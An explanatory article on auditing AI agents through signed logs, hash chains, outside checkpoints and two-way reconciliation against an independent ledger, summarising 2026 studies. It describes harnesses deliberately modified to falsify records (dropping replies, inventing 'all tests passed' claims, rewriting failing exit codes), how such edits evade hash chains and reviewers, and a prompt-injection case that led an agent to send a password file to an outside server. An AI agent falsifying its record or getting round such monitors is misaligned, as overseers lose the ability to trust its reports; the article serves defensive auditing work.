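# Verifying signed logs of AI agent actions when the signer did not observe the events

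## What a signature on an agent's log establishes

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, by running commands, editing files, querying databases or sending email. The model only produces text. A program called the harness passes the model's requests to the tools, returns the results, and usually writes the log. The organisation that runs the agent and its harness is the operator. When someone later disputes what an agent did, or asks how it performed in a test, the checker typically has to work from a log or transcript of the run, called the record.

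Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the kind of system. As Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent. Vendors and researchers have responded with signed logs. A valid signature shows who vouched for a record and that the record has not changed since, but not that the events happened or that none are missing. Auditors and cryptographers have known this for decades, but most of the work applying it to AI agents dates from 2026, and much of it is in preprints.

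### Who signs, and what they could have observed

An attestation is a signed statement that a record is true, complete or unchanged. The signer is the person, organisation or program whose signature or initials appear on it. An observer is a party that perceived or captured the event itself. The signer of an agent log is often not an observer of the events in it, and the signature does not show whether the two are the same party.

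The harness comes closest to observing everything because each message between the model and its tools passes through it, but it captures only its own end of the exchange. For example, it records the mail server's reply that a message was accepted, but not what the recipient got. The bigger problem is that the harness also writes the log, so its signature does not independently confirm what the log says. The title of *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes from the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct does not prove that conduct.

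Operators sign logs through their staff or through a program downstream of the agent. NovaFabric, an experimental system for sealing records of agent runs, uses a program. The machine that runs the agent writes events to a local buffer. A separate collector reads the buffer, groups the entries and signs each batch, since signing is too slow to do while the agent works. The collector has access only to the entries, not to the events themselves. If the buffer fills up, the system drops or summarises events to avoid stalling the agent. These are sensible engineering choices, but *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and no later check will detect it.

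A service that an agent calls, such as a mail gateway or payment provider, observes the request it receives, including the recipient or the amount, and its own response. It can sign a record of that one action, called a receipt. It does not observe the agent's calls to other services or the instructions the model was following.

A human may review an action before or after it happens. Someone who approves an email in a chat window has seen a dialog box and possibly the attachment. The log then records what Zhao calls an interface event attributed to an account, which is not evidence of what the person understood. A reviewer who initials the transcript a week later has observed only the transcript. An outside evaluator captured the events if it ran the tests on its own machines. If the developer ran them and sent the transcripts, the evaluator has only read them, whatever its reputation.

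### Integrity, occurrence, completeness, authorisation

Four properties of a record need separate checks. Integrity means that the record has not changed since someone sealed it. Occurrence means that every event in it happened as described. Completeness means that it includes every relevant event. Zhao borrows the distinction between occurrence and completeness from ISA 315, an international auditing standard, where it applies to entries in a company's books. Authorisation means that somebody entitled to approve the action approved it, with its exact recipient and attachment, before it took place.

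A record can pass one of these checks and fail another. In a teaching example by Zhao, a firm hands over an agent's signed log for March, and the signature verifies. The log lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, and the firm's mail gateway holds all three, so the entries describe real events. The gateway also shows a fourth email from the same account. Either the log is incomplete or a person was using the agent's account, and the signature can't show which.

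A log can also be incomplete when every action has an entry, because the entries may lack detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can work out from the log what the agent did.

### Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a short value from the exact bytes of a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that value against the file, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that someone used the private key to sign those exact bytes. It shows that a particular person signed them only to the extent that that person alone controlled the key.

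Some systems use an HMAC, which takes less computation than a signature and uses one secret key to both make and check the mark. Anyone who can check an HMAC can therefore forge one. The current release of BioFirewall, a program that screens AI-written plans for genome editing, keeps its HMAC key in the same process as the screen. Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) write in *BioFirewall* that such a key shows that nobody without access to that process altered the document, "and nothing stronger". For real deployments, they want the key held elsewhere and a party that cannot sign to do the checking.

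Logs grow entry by entry, and the usual way to protect the whole sequence is a hash chain. A hash function H computes a short fingerprint from any input, and finding two inputs with the same fingerprint is infeasible in practice. Each entry in the chain gets a fingerprint that also depends on the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i-1))

with some fixed starting value h_0. Take a log with three entries: the agent opens a client folder, emails a document to an outside address, and writes a summary. Code these as the numbers 12, 45 and 30, set h_0 = 0, and let a toy function stand in for H: add three times the previous fingerprint to the entry, then keep the remainder after division by 97. (A real hash function is nothing like this simple, but the toy works out by hand.) The fingerprints are h_1 = 12, h_2 = 45 + 36 = 81, and h_3 = 30 + 243 = 273, which leaves 79.

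Now suppose the operator wishes the email had not been sent. In the table below, a checkpoint is an outside party's record of the log's latest fingerprint and number of entries.

| What happened to the log | Entries | Fingerprints | Does the chain verify? | Checkpoint held outside | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12, 45, 30 | 12, 81, 79 | Yes | 3 entries, 79 | Yes |
| Operator edits 45 to 46 and recomputes nothing | 12, 46, 30 | 12, 81, 79 | No | 3 entries, 79 | Chain already fails |
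| Operator deletes 45 and rebuilds the chain | 12, 30 | 12, 66 | Yes | 3 entries, 79 | No |
| Operator cuts off the last entry | 12, 45 | 12, 81 | Yes | 3 entries, 79 | No |
| Harness never logged the email | 12, 30 | 12, 66 | Yes | 2 entries, 66 | Yes |

Hash chains are good at catching the clumsy edit in the second row. They miss a deletion followed by a rebuild, because the operator can compute a fresh chain and has the key to sign it again. Only the outsider's note reveals the deletion. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) makes the same distinction between an adversary who can edit files and one who can recompute the whole chain, and concludes that a chain on its own stops only the first.

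Removing entries from the end of the log is even easier. The fingerprints 12 and 81 remain correct because neither depends on later entries. As Mahaboob Ali and colleagues put it, every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If the harness signed each fingerprint as it computed it, the last entry of the shortened log still has a genuine signature, so someone can shorten the log without the key. A checkpoint should therefore contain the number of entries as well as the fingerprint.

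The last row is the most serious case. Its log is identical to the rebuilt log two rows above. Only the outsider's note can distinguish a deleted email from one the harness never recorded, and in the last row the note agrees with the log because the outsider noted down what the harness submitted. Zhao turns this into a proof by comparing two possible histories of the same month. In one, the agent had permission for every email. In the other, it sent one more without permission, and the log omits that email. The log, signatures, chain and checkpoint are the same in both histories, so a rule that reads only those must return the same verdict for both and can never safely confirm that every email had permission. The proof assumes a writer that omits events but never invents any. Real writers can do both, as Dai and colleagues showed by making a coding harness falsify its own log while its hash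 chain still verified.

A checkpoint can reveal a deletion only if it is taken after the entry is written and before it is deleted. An outsider who takes one every midnight will not notice an entry that the harness wrote at noon and the operator deleted at three. The outsider must also be independent. *Halo-record*, an August 2026 Help Net Security article about an open-source logging package for agents, describes a witness that periodically stores those two numbers. It adds that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customer.

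### Where these tools come from

None of these techniques is new. Seyedkazemi Ardebili traces hash linking to Haber and Stornetta's 1991 work on dating digital documents. A modern timestamp comes from an outside authority, which signs a fingerprint of the file together with the current time. This shows that the file existed in that form by then, but not when, or whether, the events in it took place. A timestamp is also weaker than a checkpoint in one respect. The operator usually keeps it with the log, and can discard both and get a new timestamp for a rebuilt log. The only trace is a somewhat later date than expected.

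Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) addresses logs kept on a machine that an attacker might capture. In the conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer. After each entry, it replaces the key with a hash of the key and erases the old one. An attacker who breaks in after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501 and cannot compute the earlier keys from it, so they cannot forge the first 500 entries. When the log is finished, the machine writes a closing record and then destroys the final key, to stop an attacker from passing off a shortened log as complete.

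Schneier and Kelsey state at the start that nothing can protect entries written after an attacker takes over the machine, because the attacker then controls what it logs. Cryptography also cannot prevent deletion, only reveal it, and only if the machine eventually contacts the trusted computer. Their scheme therefore suits a machine that is trustworthy at first and later compromised. A dispute about an AI agent often concerns whether the harness or the operator was trustworthy from the first entry on, and if not, the scheme protects none of the log.

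Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the party that builds and signs the log is never trusted. After every event, it must publish a signed commitment to the whole log so far. Outside auditors collect and compare these commitments and demand proof that each later one extends the earlier ones, which also catches a logger that shows different histories to different people. With a plain hash chain, such proofs are large. Crosby and Wallach instead arrange the hashes in a tree, the structure that public transparency logs use today. For a log of 80 million events, this cuts the proof that one event is present from 800 megabytes to 3 kilobytes. They caution that tampering goes undetected if nobody audits the log, and that a malicious client can still submit garbage data to it.

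Nian and colleagues grade the protection of an agent's log on four levels:

- Level 0, none: anyone with access can change entries unnoticed.
- Level 1, append-only: the system does not allow deletion or reordering, but no cryptography binds the entries.
- Level 2, hash-chained: a change to one entry breaks the links after it.
- Level 3, signed: a third party can verify entries or batches without relying on the original system.

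Reaching the top level adds little delay. Nian and colleagues cite a tool that checks each action before the agent takes it and writes signed, hash-chained records, taking a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. But the scale measures only integrity, so a level 3 log can leave out half of what happened. The scale also has no level for a checkpoint held by an outside party, which would catch a rebuilt chain. In practice, developers leave that checkpoint for later. BioFirewall provides a hook for publishing the latest fingerprint but runs no outside store. Dos Santos wrote and tested a penetration-testing tool whose chain passed its tests for altered, removed and reordered records, but its outside anchoring existed only as a design.

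### Ways a signed record can be wrong

The signature verifies in all six rows of the table. Dai and colleagues sort false records into omissions, fabrications and rewrites. Signed records can also mislead when every line in them is true, as in the last three rows.

| What is wrong | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Event omitted | The agent sent four emails; the log lists three | The mail gateway's delivery log |
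| Event invented | The log reports a test run that never took place | A list of the processes that actually ran |
| Content changed before signing | A failed test appears as passed | The exit code of the test, captured outside the harness |
| Signed without reading | A reviewer initials a transcript unopened | Signs of the reading itself, such as access times or specific comments |
| Signed for the wrong object | A signed configuration with an approval step serves as proof that people approved | The log of the run |
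| Selected from several runs | The operator runs a test five times and submits the best | A count of all runs, kept by someone else |

Only the record of a run can show what an agent did. A configuration file shows what the agent could do, but it looks like evidence, so a signer acting in good faith can easily sign it by mistake. One safeguard is for the attestation to state its own limits. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes a model by Brömme in which every evidentiary claim about an agent's work includes a statement of what it does not establish.

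Logs can also omit events without anyone acting in bad faith. In ten test scenarios, Seyedkazemi Ardebili found that NovaFabric captured every expected call to a model or to a tool over the protocol it monitors. But its records were only about 65 per cent complete when measured against all the kinds of evidence the scenarios declared, because the system does not yet capture some categories of event. Its seal would still verify on all of these records.

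### Two-way reconciliation

The first three rows of the table share the same remedy, an independent record, which is an account of the same events by a party that the writer of the first record does not control. Two-way reconciliation matches the two accounts in both directions. The checker first looks in the agent's log for each event in the independent record, and any event without a match is a candidate omission. The checker then looks in the independent record for each entry in the log, and any entry without a match is a candidate invention. A rewritten entry tends to turn up in both checks, because the log lacks the original and the independent record lacks the rewritten version.

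The checker has to compare the log against the gateway's records and the gateway's records against the log. A checker who only confirms that each logged email reached the gateway will pass a log with half the emails missing. Comparing totals isn't enough, because a log with one email missing and one invented has the same total as the gateway. The checker has to match individual events, using details such as the recipient, the fingerprint of the attachment, or an identifier that both systems record. A log that records only "email sent" gives the checker little to match on.

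The method can only check actions that the independent record covers. If the agent can send mail by a route that avoids the gateway, that mail will be missing from both records, and they will still agree. Whether a record counts as independent also depends on whom the checker doubts. Zhao counts a gateway as independent when a different team in the same firm runs it. That is enough for a manager who suspects the agent or the people running it, but a customer who suspects the firm needs a record from outside it.

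## Coding-agent records compared with a ledger kept outside the agent

In a 2026 preprint, Dai and colleagues tried two-way reconciliation on coding agents, which read, edit and test software. They compared it with two simpler checks: verifying the harness's seal on its own log, and having someone read the log carefully.

The researchers first audited 16 open-source frameworks that developers already ship, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None of the 16 kept such a record, and 13 had nothing similar. The other three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it, and only one of them added a checksum. A language model did the audit and had to quote a file and line number for every verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks and gave partial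 credit on the last. People did not recheck this finding. Two human annotators did recheck 33 of the audit's other verdicts and agreed with 26, just short of the team's 80 per cent threshold, so the paper bases no claims on those verdicts.

### What the seal and the readers caught

Five of the 16 harnesses then ran 14 programming tasks. Three are products (aider, cline and opencode) and two are research tools (SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent). Eight tasks recreate faults from real production incidents in newly written code, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of real software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice, for at most seven minutes. The harnesses used Claude Sonnet 5 for the first 140 runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro for another 140, and three of them used GPT-5.5 for 84 more.

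To test how well a hash chain protects aider's record, Dai and colleagues added one and modified aider to falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a claim the model never made, that every test had passed on a re-run. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

The test of readers used 115 records from the Sonnet runs. The team copied each record and changed the copy in one place, removing an entry in 46 cases, rewriting one in 28 and inventing one in 41. A rewrite might turn a failed test into a passed one, or swap one filename for another. Early versions of the altering script left traces, such as duplicate identifiers and token counts that no longer added up. The team repaired the script over five rounds, until Claude Sonnet 5, shown an original and its altered copy side by side, could no longer reliably pick out the altered one. It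 then chose correctly 57.5 per cent of the time. A DeepSeek model did better than chance on the same pairs, at 60.9 per cent, mostly by spotting the invented entries.

Each reader then saw one version at a time, along with two items that the harness had not written: the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code at the end. The readers were three models and 20 human volunteers. Three volunteers read each copy, and the majority decided. The table gives the share of records that each reader called altered.

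| Reader | All altered copies | Entry removed | Entry rewritten | Entry invented | Unaltered originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 39% | 39% | 66% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 22% | 46% | 80% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 83% | 79% | 93% | 42% |
| Human majority | 37% | 35% | 25% | 46% | 10% |

Sonnet did best overall but still missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught 85 per cent, but it also flagged many unaltered records. When the altered entry was among the smallest quarter, Gemini flagged 97 per cent of the altered copies and 83 per cent of the originals. Some of these false alarms came from placeholders that the team had substituted for repeated passages to make long records fit. The placeholders raised Gemini's false-alarm rate by about ten percentage points.

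At these rates, neither model would screen records well. If 50 in every 1,000 records contained one careful alteration, Sonnet would flag about 24 of those 50, along with about 49 unaltered records. Gemini would flag about 43 of the 50 and nearly 400 unaltered records.

Whether a model flags a false record also depends on how the question is put. When Sonnet read the 14 aider records with the invented claim about passing tests and was asked only what happened in the run, it quoted the claim as the agent's own report every time. Asked outright whether the record was a faithful account, it flagged all 14. A suspicious reader can notice that the record contains no output from any such test run. A missing reply leaves the reader much less evidence. Asked the same direct question about the 14 records with a missing reply, Sonnet called 7 unfaithful, but it also called 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful.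 DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest records.

### Right about the fault, wrong about the evidence

These readers are much better at diagnosis, which is what people usually want from an agent's log. Given the record, Sonnet correctly named the fault that the agent had worked on in 91 per cent of runs, DeepSeek in 81 and Gemini in 74. Given only the final code, none of them got above 17 per cent. (Three models graded the answers and the majority counted. The strictest grader alone would have put Sonnet at 72.)

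But a correct diagnosis can rest on bad evidence. For every answer, each reader had to quote the passages it relied on and mark which were corroborated, meaning supported by something other than the agent's own words. A mechanical rule then located each passage and labelled it by its author. The standard was lenient because it counted tool output as corroboration, even though the harness itself had filed that output.

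| Reader | Corroborated, by its own account | Corroborated, by the rule | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 69% | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 48% | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96% | 41% | 55 |

Only 16 to 22 per cent of the quoted passages came from outside the harness, all of them from the two items the team had supplied. Depending on the model, 4 to 15 per cent of the quotations did not appear in the material.

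One of the mini-swe-agent records shows that a reader can be right about the fault and wrong about its evidence. A tool's output confirms that a test file is unchanged. In the next message, the agent repeats this and adds that all checks pass. Either passage will lead a reader to the right answer, but only the tool's output is independent of the agent. The study measures this gap but doesn't isolate its cause. A likely explanation is that readers can diagnose a fault without tracking who wrote what. An agent's account of its own bug fix is usually accurate, so a reader who believes it will usually name the right fault. This habit does harm only when the account is false, which is when an auditor most needs the reader.

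The labelling rule seems sound enough to support this. Five people checked it on 100 quotations and agreed with it on 82. They thought it was too generous in seven cases and too strict in one, and they couldn't find the other ten passages, which the rule had located word for word. By their judgments, the readers would therefore overrate their evidence slightly more than they do by the rule. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues also predicted in writing that Sonnet's gap in those runs would be at least 10 points, and it was 30.

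The team gave readers independent evidence by adding the outside ledger to their material. On the Sonnet runs, this changed each reader's success at naming the fault by two points or less. The readers quoted the ledger mostly for the agent's own words, which proves only that the agent said them, not that they were true. Readers might do better at using the ledger to find alterations, but they were never asked to, because the team gave that comparison to a script.

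### Where the idea of a second account comes from

Keeping a record at both ends of an exchange is an established technique in distributed computing, where machines that belong to different organisations have to cooperate without trusting each other. In *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), each machine keeps a secure record of the messages it sends and receives. If a machine misbehaves in a way that a correct machine can observe, the system eventually detects the fault and ties it irrefutably to the machine responsible. A correct machine can always defend itself against a false accusation. This protection matters as much as detection, because an operator whose agent behaved well also needs a way to prove it. The trials covered a network filesystem, a peer-to-peer system and a system for sending data to many machines at once.

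*Accountable Virtual Machines* (2010) describes a system that runs the suspect program inside a virtual machine that logs its execution. An auditor later replays the log against a known-good copy of the program. This method caught several existing cheats in the online game Counter-Strike. In a conference talk, Haeberlen (2010) claimed that if the suspect machine is faulty, any log its owner could produce will diverge during the replay. That guarantee is far stronger than a hash chain's, since replay exposes a log that was false from the start.

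Replay does not work for language models. *AUDITA* (2026), a preprint on assigning responsibility among several agents, points out that replay needs a deterministic reference version of the program. A language model can answer the same input differently each time, and no reference version exists to show what it should have answered. An auditor therefore cannot recompute the model's output and has to rely on a record made at the time. Replay also cannot detect flaws in software that the machine runs faithfully.

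### How the outside ledger works

Every harness has to call the model, and it has to act on the machine it runs on. Dai and colleagues put a recorder at both points:

1. All traffic to the model goes through a logging proxy, a relay that stores every request from the harness and every reply from the model.
2. The sandbox logs every process that starts and every file that changes. A later version also logs exit codes, the numbers that programs return when they finish, with zero meaning success.
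3. The recorders write to a database table that accepts new rows but refuses edits and deletions. A hash chain links the rows, and a public service timestamps the latest one.
4. A small program copies the harness's record while the harness is still writing it, so that any later edit shows up against the copy.
5. After the run, a script splits the harness's record into units. A unit is one piece of text from the agent, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output.

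The script then compares the record with the ledger in both directions. The forward check, which the paper calls the query, searches the record for each unit that crossed between harness and model, to find omissions. The reverse check searches the ledger for each unit in the record, to find inventions and rewrites. A match must be word for word and within a single ledger row, so that nobody can assemble a false sentence from pieces of several true ones.

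The forward and reverse checks were enough to detect all 28 falsified aider runs. The forward check detected the missing reply in all 14 runs that lacked one, and the reverse check detected the invented claim in the other 14. Neither check flagged any of the runs that the other detected.

Real records complicate the reverse check because a harness legitimately writes some text that it never exchanges with the model. Each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines for splitting it into units, and three of the five formats also need exemptions. The team defined exemptions only by a unit's place in the record, since a forger could copy its wording. Apart from these rules, the mechanism takes about 230 lines of code. The proxy adds about a millisecond to each model call.

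### How well the comparison worked

An auditor normally has a single record, has never seen the original, and must use rules fixed in advance. Each test came closer to this situation than the one before.

| Runs | Conditions | Alterations found | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, five harnesses | Script could compare each copy with its original | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
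| DeepSeek, five harnesses | One record at a time; some exemptions added after reading the records | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with all of them |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | One record at a time; every rule and exemption fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses | The same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

In the DeepSeek set, the checks found 38 of 43 inventions, all 28 rewrites and 43 of 44 omissions. With only the exemptions that the team had named beforehand, the reverse check also flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness doesn't send the last tool output back to the model when a run ends, so the output is missing from the ledger and the record seems to contain something invented. The team had foreseen this for cline, and extended the exemption to SWE-agent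 and mini-swe-agent after reading their records, which reduced the false alarms from 37 to 1. Because the team made that change after seeing the results, the 37 is the fairer guide to what happens when an auditor first meets an unfamiliar format.

The GPT-5.5 runs provide stronger evidence because the team committed every rule to its repository before the first run. The checks found all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean records. A rule that is too loose would also flag nothing, so the team compared each of 199 clean records from the DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 runs with the ledger of a run on a different task. The reverse check flagged all 199. Still, zero false alarms in 84 records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5 per cent. That bound assumes independent runs, but these runs repeat the same 14 tasks.

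On these runs, the checks missed one rewrite, which changed a test result from failed to passed in a final tool output. The reverse check exempts final outputs, so it did not cover this change.

The two remaining harnesses, cline and opencode, went through the same test later. The team's registered scoring script could not read opencode's exported database properly and found only 3 of its 8 omissions. Decoding the export gave 8 of 8. The total of 52 out of 56 uses the decoded export, a reading the team chose after seeing the result. With the script as registered, the total would be 47.

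Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and had it try to get false entries past the checks. This exposed one gap, which they repaired and retested.

### The tool calls that SWE-agent left out

The forward check correctly flagged 15 of the 84 clean records from the GPT-5.5 runs. All 15 came from SWE-agent, which the team had run as released.

SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one in a reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call. The saved record omits both the rejected reply and the rejection. The same happens when the model adds an argument that the harness doesn't allow. The saved records contain nothing false and appear complete, but they omit 37 of the 412 tool calls that GPT-5.5 sent, across 19 of the 28 runs. The forward check flags only 15 of those 19 runs under its registered thresholds.

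Nobody was hiding the missing replies, and the harness rejected them instead of executing them. The gap is therefore harmless for someone who only wants to know what happened to the code. It is more serious for an investigator who wants to know what the model tried to do, because the missing replies are the evidence of those attempts. The gap also depends on the model. By the same checks, 15 of SWE-agent's 28 records with GPT-5.5 would mislead a reader, but only 4 of its 28 with Sonnet, so an operator who tested the harness with one model could easily miss what it does with another.

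The team compared 365 unaltered records from ordinary runs with the ledger and found that 33 of them, about one in eleven, would mislead a reader. The SWE-agent harness produced 31 of those 33.

### Why the ledger needs both sides

A deceptive harness can write a false record and also give the model false information, so that the model's replies will agree with the record. To test this, Dai and colleagues modified mini-swe-agent so that whenever the task's test failed, the harness changed the exit code to zero and replaced the output with a passing summary before either the model or the record received it.

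The model side of the ledger cannot reveal the false output. The harness really did send that output to the model, and the proxy stored it, so ledger and record match. The provider's copy of the traffic would match as well. The process log reveals the falsification because the operating system reported the test program's exit code before the harness could alter it. The checking script applies two rules. The exit code in the record must equal the one that the sandbox logged for the same process, and a step that shows passing tests must not contain a test program that ended in failure. The harness had a failing result to falsify in 11 of the 14 runs, and the script flagged all 11. It flagged none of 14 honest runs.

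In two of the 14 runs, the code was still broken at the end. Sonnet correctly reported both as unfixed when it read only the record, but reported both as fixed when it was also given the ledger. Two runs prove little, but they illustrate the danger of treating a ledger as independent evidence when it only repeats the agent's own claims.

The process log alone is not enough either, because it shows that a test ran and failed but not what the model said about it. It would have missed every invented sentence and dropped reply in the earlier tests. Checking both the process log and the traffic still misses some falsehoods, since exit codes show whether a program reported an error but not what it printed. If a command succeeds and the harness changes a figure in its output before passing it to both the model and the record, the traffic and exit code will still match the record even though the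 figure is wrong.

### What the ledger takes on trust

The design assumes that the harness can neither write to the ledger nor reach the model except through the proxy. The early runs did not enforce this. Each harness inherited a database connection that would have let it insert its own rows, although none of the five did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the team gave the recorders separate database accounts and confined each harness to a closed network whose only exit was the proxy. No connection left the network by another route in any of the 84 runs.

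The ledger is also reliable only if the operator is honest, because the operator owns the database and can remove the protection against edits. For model traffic, however, the model provider stores its own copy of each call. The team retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs. They matched the ledger byte for byte, and the checks gave the same results when run on them.

This is the strongest evidence in the study for a customer's purposes, but it covers one provider and only half of the ledger. The other half, the process log, exposed the falsified test results, and nobody outside holds a copy of it. The provider also returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls from Cline and 234 of 316 from opencode, both of which stream their requests, though every returned copy matched. Somebody also has to collect the copies promptly. The team fetched its own within 24 hours.

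Seven-minute coding tasks in a sandbox are also a favourable setting for the ledger. When an agent works for days or through remote services, there is much more to capture and store, and the recorders capture only what happens on the local machine. The ledger as the team stores it takes 2.78 times as much space as the records it checks, mainly because two harnesses rewrite their entire record at every step and the copying program keeps each version. The necessary content alone would take 1.08 times as much.

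### Watching agents from the operating system

Several groups have built recorders that could supply the process side of such a ledger on ordinary working machines. They use eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. These programs can record each process started, file opened and network connection made, without changes to the agent's software.

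*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads the traffic between agent and model at the point where the machine encrypts and decrypts it. The tool also collects kernel events from the agent's process and every process that it starts. It links the two streams by process ancestry, matching filenames or commands, and timing within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. In tests with Claude Code, it slowed three programming jobs by an average of 2.9 per cent, over three runs of each.

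In one trial, a web page carried a hidden instruction that led an agent to read a system password file and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence and condensed it from 521 events to 37, which a second language model judged to be an attack. In another trial, AgentSight followed six agents working on the same code and showed them blocking each other over locked files. These are case studies, so they give no detection rate, and Zheng and colleagues did not compare their trace with the agent's own record. The final judgement also comes from a language model reading a trace, although here the agent didn't write the trace.

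An agent can also cause events long after it has stopped. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that an attacker tricked into installing an hourly scheduled job. An hour after the agent exits, the system's scheduler runs the job, which opens a connection to the attacker. AgentSight follows only the agent's process and its descendants, and its half-second window for matching events is too short to cover the delay. AgentLoupe instead labels each exchange with the model and passes the label on to the processes, files and network connections that the exchange leads to. When the scheduler opened the job's file, the label still pointed back to the original request.

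AgentLoupe slowed its test jobs by 4.5 to 8 per cent. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread, and leave a side-by-side comparison with AgentSight on such cases to future work. The claim that AgentSight would miss the scheduled job is therefore a convincing inference from AgentSight's design, but it has not been tested.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing an outside trace with an application's own log. In the test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring program later read it. Langfuse, a commonly used tool for logging what AI applications do, recorded the agent's part and nothing afterwards. Both versions of Agent-Warden reconstructed the full chain in all 30 runs on each of two types of processor, with a slowdown of 0.2 to 3.5 per cent. But the researchers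 had planted the chain and knew what to look for, so the test shows that the tool's results are repeatable but doesn't measure how much it would miss elsewhere. Agent-Warden doesn't yet cover network connections or some faster ways of reading and writing files, and it can lose its labels when the machine restarts or runs short of memory.

Anyone who relies on these three tools must trust the kernel. An agent or operator with full control of the machine can switch the tools off, so an outside customer would need a third party to receive the events as they happen.

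A recorder outside the agent can also lose events under heavy load. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports severe data loss in existing tamper-evident logging systems on busy machines and presents a faster system built in response. Such losses would especially harm two-way reconciliation. If the recorder drops an event that the harness honestly logged, the reverse check wrongly flags the harness's entry as invented. If the harness also left out the event, neither check detects the omission.

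## Checking a claim that a person approved every email an agent sent

A ledger kept outside the harness can show what an agent did, but operators also make claims about permission, commonly that a person approves every email the agent sends outside the firm. Zhao and several co-authors work through this claim for an imaginary firm. They invented all the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case shows how to reason from such records but not how often real records would settle the claim.

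The firm's agent may read the folder for one legal matter, summarise it and email documents. Three logs bear on the claim:

- The agent's own log, which the operator supplies. It is signed and hash-chained, but no outside party holds a checkpoint.
- The log of the authorisation server, a system that issues permissions. The firm's identity team runs it. Each permission is called a grant.
- The log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass. The IT department runs it. The gateway computes its own fingerprint of each attachment.

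### What the claim has to fix

Nobody can check "a person approves every external email" as it stands, because the sentence leaves open which emails it covers and what counts as approval. Zhao's team wants four things fixed before anyone reads a record:

1. **The policy and its version.** Under policy P-7, version 3, each email with an attachment to an outside address must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out.
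2. **The actions and the period.** The claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026.
3. **The records and their writers.** These are the three logs above, and the auditor must be able to obtain them.
4. **The decision rule**, which turns the records into a verdict.

The team adapted this from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. Before accepting a job under the standard, a practitioner checks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this check before anyone opens a log.

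The rewritten claim is narrower than the original, which should matter to any customer who relied on the original. For example, an agent would not breach the rewritten claim by pasting a confidential document into the body of an email with no attachment.

The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every email in scope and that each email met the policy. It is contradicted if the records show that at least one email in scope broke the policy. A missing grant proves a breach only if the log that should contain it is complete for the relevant period. Otherwise, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

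### The emails in five states of evidence

| State | What the auditor has | Which log settles it | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, with an approval step switched on | None, since a configuration records no emails | March claim undecidable |
| B: email tx-19 | All three logs, in agreement | The server's for the approval, the gateway's for the delivery | This email met P-7 |
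| C: email tx-23 | A click in the agent's chat window, a delivery, no grant | The server's, if complete | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D: email tx-31 | No grant in any surviving log | The server's would have, but the firm lost that hour of it | Undecidable for this email |
| E: a fourth email | A delivery that the agent's signed log does not list | None, since the gateway's log does not identify the sender | Undecidable for this email |

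For tx-19, the server logged at 10:02:11 that a user named Alvarez had approved grant g-5531. The agent logged the email three seconds later, and the gateway logged the delivery a second after that. The recipient and fingerprint match in all three records. This email passes the check, but every other delivery in March still needs to be checked the same way.

Email tx-23 went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation under Alvarez's account but no reference to a grant, and the server's complete log contains no matching grant. This finding concerns only compliance with the policy, and Alvarez may well have wanted the email sent.

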